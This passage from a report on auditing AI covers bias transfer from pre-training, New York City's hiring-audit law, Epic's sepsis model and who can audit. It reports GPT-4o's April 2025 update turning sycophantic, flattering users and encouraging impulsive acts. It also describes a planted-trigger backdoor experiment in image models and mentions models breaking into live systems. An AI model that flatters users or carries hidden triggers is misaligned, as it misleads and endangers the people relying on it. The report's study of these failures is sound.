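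A regulator has to know who is in the supply chain before it can divide responsibility that way, and records of this are limited. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) finds that researchers have done relatively little to document which organisations depend on which.

### Experiments on whether bias carries over

Researchers have tested directly whether social bias in a foundation model reappears downstream. The bias transfer hypothesis is the idea that stereotypes from a model's initial training, or pre-training, cause harm in later tasks. If bias does transfer, every customer could learn of the risk from a single audit of the model; otherwise, an employer can infer little about a recruitment tool from a good result for the model it runs on.

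Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, found little support for a strong version of it. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small language model by today's standards, for two tasks. In one, the model predicted which of 28 occupations a person had from their online biography. The researchers used more than 400,000 biographies and removed the pronouns, but knew which had used "she" and which "he". In the other task, the model flagged toxic comments among nearly 130,000 from Wikipedia discussion pages.

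Researchers measured bias before fine-tuning by checking, for example, how strongly the model associated "she" with "nurse". After fine-tuning, they compared how often the model correctly recognised women's and men's occupations. In between, they altered the model by adding random noise, applying a technique for removing bias, or skipping pre-training altogether.

These changes had a large effect on the first measure but very little on the second. Even after bias removal, the fine-tuned model was 1.3 times as likely to recognise a male surgeon as a female one. A regression analysis suggested that the fine-tuning data was responsible. A 10% increase in the share of "she" biographies in an occupation was associated with a 6.5% rise in the ratio of women's to men's recognition rates. A large reduction in the original model's bias, equal to the one bias removal achieved for nurses, was associated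 with a change of only 0.5%.

A downstream developer may not be able to remove bias just by balancing its data. When the researchers balanced the numbers of "she" and "he" biographies, the bias stayed almost the same. They also deleted every comment containing words such as "gay" from the toxicity data, but the pre-trained model still classified the word "gay" on its own as toxic. Deleting the comments helped only when the model had no pre-training.

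*Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (Baksi, Singh and Joshi, 2024) repeated much of this with BERT, a similar model, and again found that the fine-tuning data mattered more. Balancing the biographies failed again, but finding words that hint at gender without being pronouns and deleting the top 75 reduced bias for every occupation in the pre-trained model. The title overstates the result, because deleting words for particular groups from the toxicity data again helped only a model without pre-training.

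Other experiments found more carry-over. In *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020) first trained RoBERTa on one task with a method that discourages bias, then fine-tuned it in the ordinary way on new data. One test looked at hate speech detectors that wrongly flag harmless sentences mentioning groups such as Muslims. The score in the table adds up the differences between each group's false alarm rate and the overall rate, so lower is fairer. The data came from the websites Gab and Stormfront.

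| First training → fine-tuning | Fine-tuning only | First training without mitigation | First training with mitigation | Mitigation during fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gab → more data from Gab | 21.5 | 17.7 | 10.0 | 4.8 |
| Stormfront → Gab | 20.0 | 14.0 | 12.2 | 4.2 |
| Gab → Stormfront | 11.5 | 8.3 | 6.9 | 3.8 |

Jin and colleagues conclude that mitigation partly survives fine-tuning. The table supports this most clearly where both stages used data from the same site. In the other two rows, the extra training alone produces most of the improvement, and the further gain from mitigation is small compared with the variation between runs. In a separate test on matching pronouns to occupations, the model with upstream mitigation was slightly more biased than one trained without the first stage. Mitigation during fine-tuning worked much better in all three rows, though not on every task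 they tried.

In *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) added a yellow square to some of the dog pictures in an image model's pre-training data, then fine-tuned the model on different pictures without any squares. Adding a square to a new picture could still make the fine-tuned model misclassify it. This effect was weaker when they retrained the whole model than when they retrained only its last layer. With full retraining, they could remove the effect by spreading yellow squares evenly across the fine-tuning pictures.

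Biases that did not depend on such a planted mark also carried over. Salman and colleagues trained a model on photographs in which dogs, but not cats, always appeared with people. After fine-tuning on photographs with no people at all, the presence of a person still influenced whether the model classified an animal as a dog or a cat.

They explain this with a simple linear model, which also resolves much of their apparent disagreement with Steed and colleagues. Let the vector w hold the model's weights and let x be a fine-tuning example. Each step of fine-tuning changes w by some multiple of x. If a feature v is absent from all the fine-tuning examples, so that v · x = 0 for each, then no step can change w · v, and the model is exactly as sensitive to v after fine-tuning as before.

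Fine-tuning overwrites what the new data cover and leaves the rest unchanged. This is only a guide, because large language models aren't linear, but it fits the results well. The many associations between gender and occupation in the biographies replaced what the model had learned earlier. Once the researchers had deleted every mention of "gay", the new data could no longer correct what the model had learned about the word in pre-training.

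The interventions also differed. Steed and colleagues adjusted the model's internal representations of words, while Jin and colleagues retrained the model on a related task. Some studies used one measure of bias before fine-tuning and an unrelated one afterwards, which makes it hard to find a connection even if there is one.

These experiments are now mainly of historical interest because they used small models that classify text or images, whereas many companies today write a prompt and leave the model's weights unchanged.

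In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) tested prompting with four open language models, including two versions of Llama 3. The models read 3,160 sentences that each contained two occupations and a pronoun, and had to decide which occupation the pronoun referred to. For each occupation, the researchers measured how much more often a model chose it when the pronoun was male. They applied this measure to both the model's raw next-word predictions and its answers to a prompt.

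The two sets of results had a correlation of at least 0.94 across occupations in every model. For other traits, the correlation ranged from 0.42 for nationality to 0.99 for socio-economic status. Instructions to be fair did not reliably help. The most effective existing method cut the smaller Llama model's average bias from about 28% to about 6%, but in two other models the correlation stayed above 0.9. *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models* (2024) had already reported a strong correlation even when the prompt told the model to be fair or to be biased.

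A high correlation means that the same occupations lean the same way, but the size of the bias can still differ. In the larger Llama model, the average bias fell from 22% in the raw predictions to 10% with a simple prompt, while in Falcon, another of the four models, it hardly changed. An employer could therefore use a model audit to decide which occupations to check, but not to predict how much bias to expect. The comparison is also rather favourable to transfer, because both measurements used the same sentences and the same unaltered weights. A recruitment tool that reads whole CVs works under very different conditions. No comparable experiment seems to exist yet for agents, where it would have to follow a bias through several steps and tools.

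### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A company that controls both the model and the product can also miss problematic behaviour in its checks. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind its ChatGPT chatbot. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

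The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately, including better use of user feedback, memory of earlier conversations and fresher data. One change rewarded the model during training for answers that users had given a thumbs-up, and users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

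Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran its standard tests, and the results generally looked good. A small number of users tried it and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the favourable numbers over their impressions. None of the tests it used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy.

The release was complete on 25 April, and early use over the weekend made the problem clear. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt, which reduced much of the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time.

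A test for sycophancy might well have caught the problem, and OpenAI said afterwards that it would add one. The small trial with real users missed it because the trial measured approval, which was the wrong signal. The case therefore does not show that only real use can reveal sycophancy. It is better evidence that examining changes one at a time can miss their combined effect, and that tests cover only the behaviour someone thought to include. These were also the company's own checks, and an independent auditor might have given more weight to the testers' unease.

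An emergency change to ChatGPT's system prompt protects people who use ChatGPT, but it wouldn't reach the users of a product that another company builds on the same model, because that company writes its own system prompt.

### Whether safety is a property of the model

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) points out that traditional safety engineering assesses a system in the setting where people use it. For a self-driving car, that includes the road layout, speed limits and weather. Research on frontier AI typically looks at dangers that don't depend on a particular application, such as a model that evades human control or explains how to make a bomb.

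Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) criticise that second approach in *AI safety is not a model property*. They argue that, with a few exceptions, asking whether a model is safe is meaningless without specifying a context. One of their examples is phishing, in which a fraudulent email lures someone to a harmful web page. The email may be an ordinary message about a deadline with a link to click. Only the linked page is malicious, and the model that writes the email has no access to it. A developer could prevent this use only by making the model refuse to write emails. In their view, the main defences belong elsewhere, for example in software that scans emails and blocks known malicious addresses.

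The phishing argument is convincing, and it limits what any model audit can show about misuse. But the essay is mainly about misuse, which makes its claim narrower than its title. Narayanan and Kapoor say that the argument applies less strongly to problems such as bias and accidents, and they accept that studying the model makes sense where the worry is people relying on wrong medical or legal advice. They also list exceptions within misuse, including AI-made child sexual abuse material and copyrighted text that a model has memorised. Cullen (2024) replies in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or the setting, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. That seems right, and for auditing it would be useful to sort hazards by whether they can be assessed in the model alone or only in the system or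 setting where it is used.

Memorised data stay in the model when a company builds on it, since the company can filter them from the output but cannot remove them from the model. The patient's message and chart, by contrast, were supplied to the model by Epic's software, so a leak of them is a fault in the product that an audit of GPT-4 could not have found.

Dangerous capabilities also carry over from a model to its applications, and on this point the essay is dated. Narayanan and Kapoor judged that openly available models added little risk in one area of cybersecurity, the automated search for software flaws, but they did so before the break-ins by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. The ability to break into live systems is in the model's weights, whatever the customer wants the model for. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want outside testers to find out what attackers could do with the best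 models, as an early warning, and an auditor of a frontier model would do much of that work anyway.

If an auditor shows that a model can do something dangerous, that finding holds for every product with the same weights unless another component blocks the ability. A failure to find such an ability is less likely to hold, because a downstream developer may supply what the auditor's test lacked by connecting the model to new tools or fine-tuning it on specialist data.

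### Which findings carry over

The sorting below assumes that the application runs the same version of the model the auditor examined. It relies partly on judgement because experiments have tested only a few of these cases.

These findings carry over:

- **How the developer behaved.** Where the training data came from and whether staff followed the release procedure are facts about the past that no customer can change.
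- **A dangerous ability that the auditor demonstrated.** The application may block its use, but someone then has to check that the block works.
- **Text that the model has memorised.**

These carry over in part:

- **The direction of a bias.** In prompted models, the same groups tend to come off worse, but the size of the difference can change a great deal. After fine-tuning, even the direction needs a new check wherever the new data cover the subject.
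- **Error rates for each type of case.** A deployer can combine them with its own mix of cases, provided that its prompts and added data don't change the rates themselves.
- **Resistance to attack.** An attack that worked on the model is worth trying on the product. A model that withstood attacks may become weaker after fine-tuning or under conflicting instructions.

These do not carry over:

- **An average error rate.** It describes the auditor's mix of cases.
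- **The absence of a dangerous ability,** once the application adds tools, data or further training.
- **Good results for each component separately.** They leave out what the components do to one another.
- **How people use the output, and what happens to those affected.** An auditor can learn these only from the application in use.

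## What an audit of a deployed application examines

An application auditor starts with the finished product, including its prompts and added data, along with the staff who work with it and the people it affects. Mökander and colleagues divide the work into two parts. In a functionality audit, the auditor checks what the application is for and whether the underlying model suits that purpose. In an impact audit, the auditor looks only at the application's effects on users, different groups of people and the natural environment, regardless of its design or the intentions behind it.

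### Functionality audits

The auditor first checks whether the application's purpose is lawful and ethical. If it isn't, Mökander and colleagues would keep the application off the market, however well it works.

The auditor then compares the application's purpose with the model's intended uses and known limits, and checks whether the company that built the application overstates what it can do. To do this, the auditor needs the application's marketing, contracts and prompts, and the model developer's account of what the model is and isn't meant for. If the developer never wrote one, the auditor has nothing to compare the application with, which is one reason Mökander and colleagues also want audits of developers.

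In Groningen, a functionality auditor might have tried to send a draft straight to a patient to check that the software blocks this. They might also have asked what evidence OpenAI had about GPT-4's reliability in medical Dutch.

A system's purpose can change after launch. A recruiter may buy software to rank job applications and then, in a busy month, read only the top 20. The software is now in effect rejecting everyone else, although its code hasn't changed. This won't appear in contracts or manuals, so the auditor has to ask the recruiters or watch them work.

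Mökander and colleagues warn against confusing an application audit with certification. A certifier needs a standard set in advance and an institution that protects the integrity of the process. An auditor can report what an application does without either.

### Impact audits and the evidence they need

Mökander and colleagues propose that, before launch, the auditor test the application in a sandbox, a closed environment where mistakes harm nobody, and consider effects that testing wouldn't reveal. After launch, software can continuously check for forbidden outputs, while companies or government agencies periodically carry out more tailored evaluations.

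Logs are usually the easiest evidence to collect. The Groningen logs recorded how often doctors started from GPT-4's draft and how much of its text they kept, but they couldn't show whether a doctor who left a sentence unchanged had read it carefully.

Outcomes are closer to what matters. They include later diagnoses, complaints and injuries at a hospital, or who got an interview and who got the job at an employer. Some outcomes never happen. An employer doesn't learn how well the applicants it rejected would have done, so it is much harder for an auditor to measure whether a hiring tool rejects the wrong people than whether it rejects more women than men.

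Interviews can explain patterns in the logs. An auditor could ask the Groningen oncologists why they started from the draft in only 21% of their replies, or ask patients whether the replies answered their questions. Mökander and colleagues want such qualitative evidence about people's experience alongside the statistics.

People don't always describe their own habits accurately, so the auditor may also need to observe staff. The auditor could plant known errors in drafts inside a dummy system and count how many the doctors correct. Repeating this at the end of a night shift and on a quiet morning would show whether doctors miss more errors when they are tired or busy, which no test of the model could show.

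Even with this evidence, it can be hard to tell what the application caused. If patients wait less after a hospital introduces a tool, the reason may be that the hospital also hired more nurses that month. The auditor can compare wards that have the tool with wards that get it later, ideally with the order chosen at random. Wider effects on society are much harder to trace to an application. Mökander and colleagues point to researchers' long struggle to establish whether Facebook's recommendations polarise people, and suggest that legislators may have to specify which effects count.

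### New York City's hiring law

New York City requires one narrow kind of impact audit under *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021), which took effect in July 2023. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), it was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems.

An automated employment decision tool is software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in hiring or promotion. Before using one, an employer must have an independent auditor test it for bias. The test must be less than a year old, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tool Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023), a presentation by New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates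 that it uses the tool. The penalty is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

Under the department's rules, software counts as substantially assisting a decision only if the employer does one of the following:

- relies on its score or ranking alone
- gives that output more weight than any other criterion
- uses the output to overrule a conclusion reached in another way, including by a person

Two employers can buy identical software and have different legal duties. Wright and colleagues point out that a job seeker could encounter the same tool at two employers and be protected by an audit at only one. The employer decides whether its use of the tool falls within the law, and nobody outside the company has a formal way to challenge that decision.

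The required audit covers sex, race and ethnicity, and combinations of these, but not age, disability or pregnancy. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), Galdon Clavell and González Sendino of the audit firm Eticas describe the law's tests as a minimum set. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that the law also doesn't specify how the auditor gets access to the tool, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. An auditor may exclude some periods from the historical data if the report discloses this.

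### The impact ratio

The central figure in these audits is the impact ratio. To calculate it, take the share of a group that the tool advances and divide it by the share for the group that does best:

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ highest selection rate of any group

Suppose a tool scores applicants and the employer interviews everyone above a cut-off. If 21% of women and 30% of men get interviews, the impact ratio for women is 0.21 ÷ 0.30 = 0.70. The employer then lowers the cut-off, and 54% of women and 60% of men get interviews, so the ratio rises to 0.54 ÷ 0.60 = 0.90.

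| | Strict cut-off | Lower cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Women advanced | 21% | 54% |
| Men advanced | 30% | 60% |
| Impact ratio for women | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Women rejected | 79% | 46% |
| Men rejected | 70% | 40% |
| Women's rejection rate ÷ men's | 1.13 | 1.15 |

Both columns use the same model, applicants and scores, and differ only in the employer's cut-off, which a model auditor would never see. Relying on one measure can mislead an auditor, because the change in cut-off makes the impact ratio much better but the comparison of rejection rates in the bottom row slightly worse for women. As an employer advances more applicants, every group's selection rate approaches 100% and the impact ratio approaches 1, whatever the quality of the model.

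American regulators have long used a rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, that treats an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. The tool in the example would fail this test with the strict cut-off and pass it with the lower one. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although it may be breaking others, such as the Illinois ban on AI with discriminatory effects in employment decisions.

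For tools that produce a score, the law sets the cut-off at the median score instead of the employer's real cut-off, so about half of the applicants in the data count as successful. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues call this unrealistic in *Auditing the Audits* (2025), because employers choose their own cut-offs. If equal numbers of women and men had applied in the example, the strict cut-off would have advanced about 26% of applicants and the lower one 57%. An audit at the median would therefore probably have produced a ratio closer to 0.90, even if the employer always used the strict cut-off.

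Sample size matters too. If the 21% and 30% came from 100 women and 100 men, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates would run from about 0.43 to 1.14, which is compatible with either severe bias against women or a small advantage for them. With 10,000 of each, the interval would narrow to between 0.67 and 0.73.

Audit results often omit the smallest groups, because an auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Wright and colleagues found that reports omitted 20% of impact ratios for this reason, mostly for Indigenous groups.

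### How many employers published an audit

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues sent 155 students to look for audits as a job seeker might. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers, chosen largely from companies that had hired Cornell graduates. The students and researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit.

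The researchers explain that nobody can know whether the 95% of employers with no audit on their websites were breaking the law. Such an employer might not use this kind of tool, might have decided the law did not cover its tool, or might still be looking for an auditor. It might also have an audit and be hiding it. The researchers call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in the city.

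Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) describes employers who avoided the tools more generally, even though the city wasn't enforcing the law. It's unclear whether this helps or hurts applicants, because nobody publishes impact ratios for the human recruiters who take over.

Employers also have a reason to keep an unfavourable audit private. A published ratio below 0.8 could help an applicant or a federal agency sue for discrimination. Wright and colleagues calculate that the theoretical maximum fine for not complying is $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case can cost much more. Auditors told researchers in a companion study that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer in New York took down a report with ratios below 0.8, though it may have done so because it stopped using the tool.

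If employers publish mainly good results, the published results will make the tools look better than they are. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. Yet in the companion study, people in the audit industry said many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule.

### What the published audits contained

Gerchick and colleagues later assembled a larger collection of 116 audits, from 44 reports published up to early November 2024. They spent hundreds of hours finding them because the city keeps no central register. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier nine out of 386, because it counts audits with any low ratio, and one audit can contain many ratios. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, so an auditor who had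 only compared women with men overall would have missed them.

The audits often did not examine the employer's own hiring. The law lets auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer can post an audit containing little or no data about its own applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found identical results in reports from different employers. For example, JetBlue, Pfizer and two other companies posted audits of tools from the vendor HireVue that probably drew on the same analyses. Pooling gives the auditor a larger sample but averages over employers' different cut-offs.

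The law permits test data when there isn't enough historical data, and about 16% of the reports relied on it. In one case the auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random number function. In another, the test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate. Such results have no clear connection to what happens to real applicants.

Missing demographic data caused the most widespread problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and the calculation leaves them out. In several audits, these applicants outnumbered those who had given this information.

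Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter. Let x be the number of applicants whose group is unknown. If all of them might belong to one particular group, that group's true selection rate lies between two limits:

selected ÷ (applied + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + x) ÷ (applied + x)

For example, suppose 40 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men advance, and another 100 applicants did not state their sex. The reported ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.80. If the 100 unknown applicants were all women, the women's rate would be 40 ÷ 200 = 20% if none of them advanced and 140 ÷ 200 = 70% if all of them did, giving ratios of 0.40 and 1.40.

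On this method, 70% of the impact ratios that could be checked might have been below 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that this is a worst case, because the applicants whose group is unknown are unlikely to all come from one group. When they instead assumed that these applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%. Even the milder assumption leaves a lot of uncertainty, which most readers of the published ratios would not know about.

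The audits are also of little use for tracking changes over time. Gerchick and colleagues had 25 reports for 2023 but could find 2024 successors for only 13. Some employers or auditors had posted the new report at the same web address, which erased the old one. Without a version number for the tool, the researchers often couldn't tell whether a ratio had changed because of different applicants or different software. Readers also couldn't tell if a vendor updated its model the day after the audit.

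Some companies made sweeping claims anyway. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases". One auditor said that tools had passed its standards even when the race or sex of most applicants was unknown. The researchers found no published audit by this auditor with a failing result.

### How the city enforced the law

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective in a report published in December 2025. The city department responsible for enforcement had relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

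Few real complaints arrived either, probably because rejected applicants usually can't tell whether software played a part in the decision, let alone whether the employer gave its score enough weight for the law to apply.

The department had also examined the audits that 32 companies had posted and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same set and found at least 17 potential cases. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook for these reviews. Cunningham and Witt (2026) report in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* that the department also acknowledged its limited technical expertise, yet did not consistently use the help that the city's technology office had agreed to give.

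The difference between 1 and 17 is striking, especially because both teams read public documents. Neither needed special access to find most of these problems, so better access alone would not have fixed the department's reviews.

The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It promised to train its staff, send complaints to the right place and, where appropriate, interview employers and ask them to demonstrate their tools. Demonstrations could be a real improvement, because whether the law applies depends on how recruiters use a score, which a posted summary doesn't show.

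A November client alert from the law firm WilmerHale, *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), reports that the department has since gained a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and that its commissioner has made algorithmic decisions an early priority. More resources should help with the weak reviews, but they don't change what the law requires an auditor to measure. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how hiring tools affect the city's own employees but leaves the audit requirements unchanged.

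### The Epic sepsis model

A model that hospitals use to predict sepsis is an older example of why someone needs to test an application locally. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if doctors recognise it early. Epic, the company behind the Groningen drafting tool, built the model to calculate a patient's risk of sepsis from their records and alert staff when the risk is high. The model, which predates foundation models, is a fairly simple statistical formula that Epic developed from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

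Epic reported that its sepsis prediction model had an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83. This is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not. Random guessing would achieve 0.5. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, published by Andrew Wong and colleagues in 2021, found a value of 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

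The practical results were worse than one would expect from that number. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of the stays. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model would have raised an alert in 6,971 stays, but only 843 of these (12%) involved sepsis. It missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, about two-thirds. The model was of some use, since it flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, but staff would have had to respond to many false alarms to find them.

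Epic and the Michigan researchers disagreed partly because Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, while the researchers used clinical criteria. An auditor who accepted Epic's definition and repeated its calculation correctly might have confirmed the higher figure. Timing also matters, because a test that ignores it can count an alert as a success even if the alert came after a doctor had recognised sepsis and so helped nobody.

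Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model as hospitals should before using it. Tuning the threshold might have produced a better balance between missed cases and false alarms, but it couldn't have raised the area under the curve of 0.63, which is calculated across all thresholds. Retraining the model on Michigan's patients might have raised it. Epic's objection also supports local testing, because a hospital can't tune a model sensibly without measuring how it performs.

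The share of alerts that are correct also depends on how common sepsis is. With the Michigan results, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases and raised a false alarm in 17% of other stays. At a hospital where only 3% of stays involved sepsis, the same two rates would make about 6% of alerts correct:

(0.33 × 0.03) ÷ (0.33 × 0.03 + 0.17 × 0.97) ≈ 0.06

One test before launch would not have been enough either. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson et al., 2021) describes how the Michigan hospital switched off the sepsis alerts in April 2020. The pandemic had changed which patients the hospital was treating, and the model was producing spurious alerts. Epic had not changed the model, so someone had to monitor the alerts to detect the problem, which would not have appeared in a record of software versions.

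### How many hospitals test their tools

*Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) examines local testing across the United States, using a 2023 survey answered by 2,425 hospitals. About 65% of these hospitals used predictive models, and 79% of those that did had models from the company that supplied their patient records software.

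Of the hospitals that used models, 61% said they had tested them for accuracy on their own patients' data, and 44% said they had tested them for bias. Hospitals were more likely to test if they had healthier finances, belonged to a larger health system or built their own models. The hospitals that rely most on vendors' claims therefore seem the least likely to check those claims.

These figures come from hospitals' reports of their own assessments. A hospital that answered yes may have run a careful study or a quick comparison on a few hundred patients. The survey also came too early to provide much information about tools built on language models.

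Small samples, as well as cost, can make it hard to test for bias. Suppose 20 of the 200 sepsis patients a hospital sees each year belong to a particular ethnic group. If the model detects 10 of those 20 cases, its estimated detection rate for the group is 50%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. The hospital could wait several years for more cases, but by then it might be using another model. It could also pool its data with other hospitals, as employers do in New York, but the result would describe the average hospital more than this one.

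### Testing tools built on language models

An auditor can check a sepsis alert against the eventual diagnosis, but a drafted reply to a patient has no single correct version, so clinicians have to judge each draft, which is slow and expensive. The radiation oncology comparison used 51 messages. That was enough to detect a large difference in average quality between Epic's drafts and the others, but detecting rare and dangerous errors would take far more.

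If reviewers check n drafts and find no dangerous errors, the true rate of such errors could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, with 95% confidence. After 51 clean drafts, that limit is about 6%. If reviewers had checked drafts for all 919 replies in the Groningen study and found no dangerous errors, it would be about one in 300. To show that dangerous errors occur in fewer than one draft in 1,000, they would need about 3,000 clean drafts, and about another 3,000 for each group of patients they wanted to check separately, such as people who write in a second language.

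The reviewers' work also goes out of date when the model changes. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update reached ChatGPT's users within about a day, and a hospital whose supplier changes a hosted model may notice only when the drafts start to look different. The Groningen team tested each set of prompts on at least 20 old messages per category, or at least 80 in all. As a partial remedy, a hospital could keep a similar collection, run it through the tool every week and have someone look at any noticeable change in the replies. This would catch an update that made every reply longer or more flattering, but probably not one that introduced a rare error about drug doses.

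Continuous monitoring can cover far more cases, because staff are already reading the drafts. If doctors suddenly start rewriting more of them, something may have changed. A fall in editing is harder to interpret, because it could mean that the drafts have improved or that the doctors have stopped checking them, and the logs would look the same. To tell which, the hospital would have to have another clinician read a sample of the unedited replies.

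### Finding the cause of a fault

An application auditor can often show that there is a problem without being able to identify its cause. An impact ratio of 0.70 might result from the vendor's model, the employer's cut-off or a job advertisement that attracted differently qualified groups of applicants. If the employer has kept the scores, the auditor can recalculate the ratio at other cut-offs. Finding out whether the model itself undervalues certain CVs is harder, especially when its components interact.

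The most direct method is to change one component and keep everything else fixed. For example, an auditor could put the same CVs through the old and new versions of the model, or run the application with and without a filter. Employers and hospitals usually can't do this themselves. They may not know which version they are using, and the supplier may have withdrawn the old one. Wright and colleagues note that employers and the auditors they hire typically don't have access to the vendor's internal system or training data.

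Gerchick and colleagues recommend that lawmakers consider giving auditors deeper access in future laws, for example through a remote connection that lets them run any test they like without seeing the model's weights. But a vendor that built its tool on another company's foundation model may not have such access itself.

A deployer can still act without knowing the cause. It can change a cut-off, require a second reader or stop using the tool, as the Michigan hospital did when it switched off its sepsis alerts. But it usually can't repair the model. The health news outlet STAT reported in October 2022 that Epic, the sepsis model's developer, had overhauled it and was recommending that hospitals train it on their own patients' data before using it.

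## Who has the access, knowledge, authority and independence to audit

Researchers at the University of Michigan, not Epic, showed how many cases Epic's sepsis model missed. They had patients' records, the skill to analyse them and no product to sell. Epic could repair the model, but the researchers had no power to make it do so.

An auditor needs access to evidence, knowledge of the setting, authority to demand answers or changes, and independence from the result. No organisation between the developer and the patient has all four.

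### Dividing the work between companies and public bodies

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) divides evaluation into three layers. The first is capability, which covers the behaviour of the AI system and its parts, such as how often it gets facts wrong. The second is human interaction, such as whether users believe its errors. The third is systemic impact, such as whether many such errors weaken public trust in the news. The paper describes capability tests as essential but insufficient, because harm also depends on who uses a system and for what.

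Broadly, they make the companies that train models mainly responsible for the first layer, the companies that build applications for the second, and public bodies for the third, though each can contribute to the other layers.

Judged by access alone, this division suits the Groningen drafting tool fairly well. OpenAI was best placed to test GPT-4, and Epic could compare how doctors at different hospitals used the drafts. But neither company had much reason to study whether AI-written replies make patients less willing to contact a doctor, which a health ministry might want to know. The hospital was better placed than either company to find out why its doctors' habits differed so much.

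The division works less well for audits, because companies would audit the products they sell. Weidinger and colleagues, who all worked at Google DeepMind, divided up evaluation, which doesn't require independence. The table below adds independence and authority to the comparison. It describes the usual case, which a contract or law can change.

| Who | What they can see | What they know of the setting | What they can compel or change | What they gain from a good result |
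|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The whole model, its training data and internal records | Little about its customers' patients, applicants or staff | Can repair or withdraw the model | Sales, investment, an earlier launch |
| Downstream developer | Its own prompts, added data and filters | The sector, but not each workplace | Can change the product | Sales and renewed contracts |
| Deployer | Staff, procedures, logs and outcomes | More than anyone else | Can change its procedures or stop using the product | A purchase that looks justified, less legal risk |
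| Regulator | Whatever the law lets it demand | Its sector, often little about AI | Can order changes or impose fines, within its powers | No sales, but perhaps less political trouble |
| Commercial auditor | Whatever the contract allows | Depends on its specialists | Can withhold a favourable opinion | Repeat business and other contracts |
| Non-profit evaluator or academic | The public product, or more if the company agrees | Often one subject in depth | Can publish | Continued access, though a bad result may attract more attention |

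### Developers as judges of their own models

A developer can test a model while training it, inspect its internals when something seems wrong and change it the next day. No outside auditor can match this, so a developer's self-assessment will always be the first check on a foundation model and usually the most detailed.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) sets out the industry's position that outside assessments complement a developer's internal safety work but do not replace it. The Forum argues that its members know their own systems deeply, that few outside organisations can do this work rigorously and securely, and that their results are hard to compare without technical standards.

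That is a good argument for keeping internal tests, but it doesn't show that customers or regulators can rely on them alone. The Forum's own account of replication, in which an outsider reruns a developer's tests, suggests they can't. Replication often reveals problems that an honest and competent team can miss: mistakes in the original testing, scoring methods with unnoticed biases, or results that change when someone slightly rewords a prompt.

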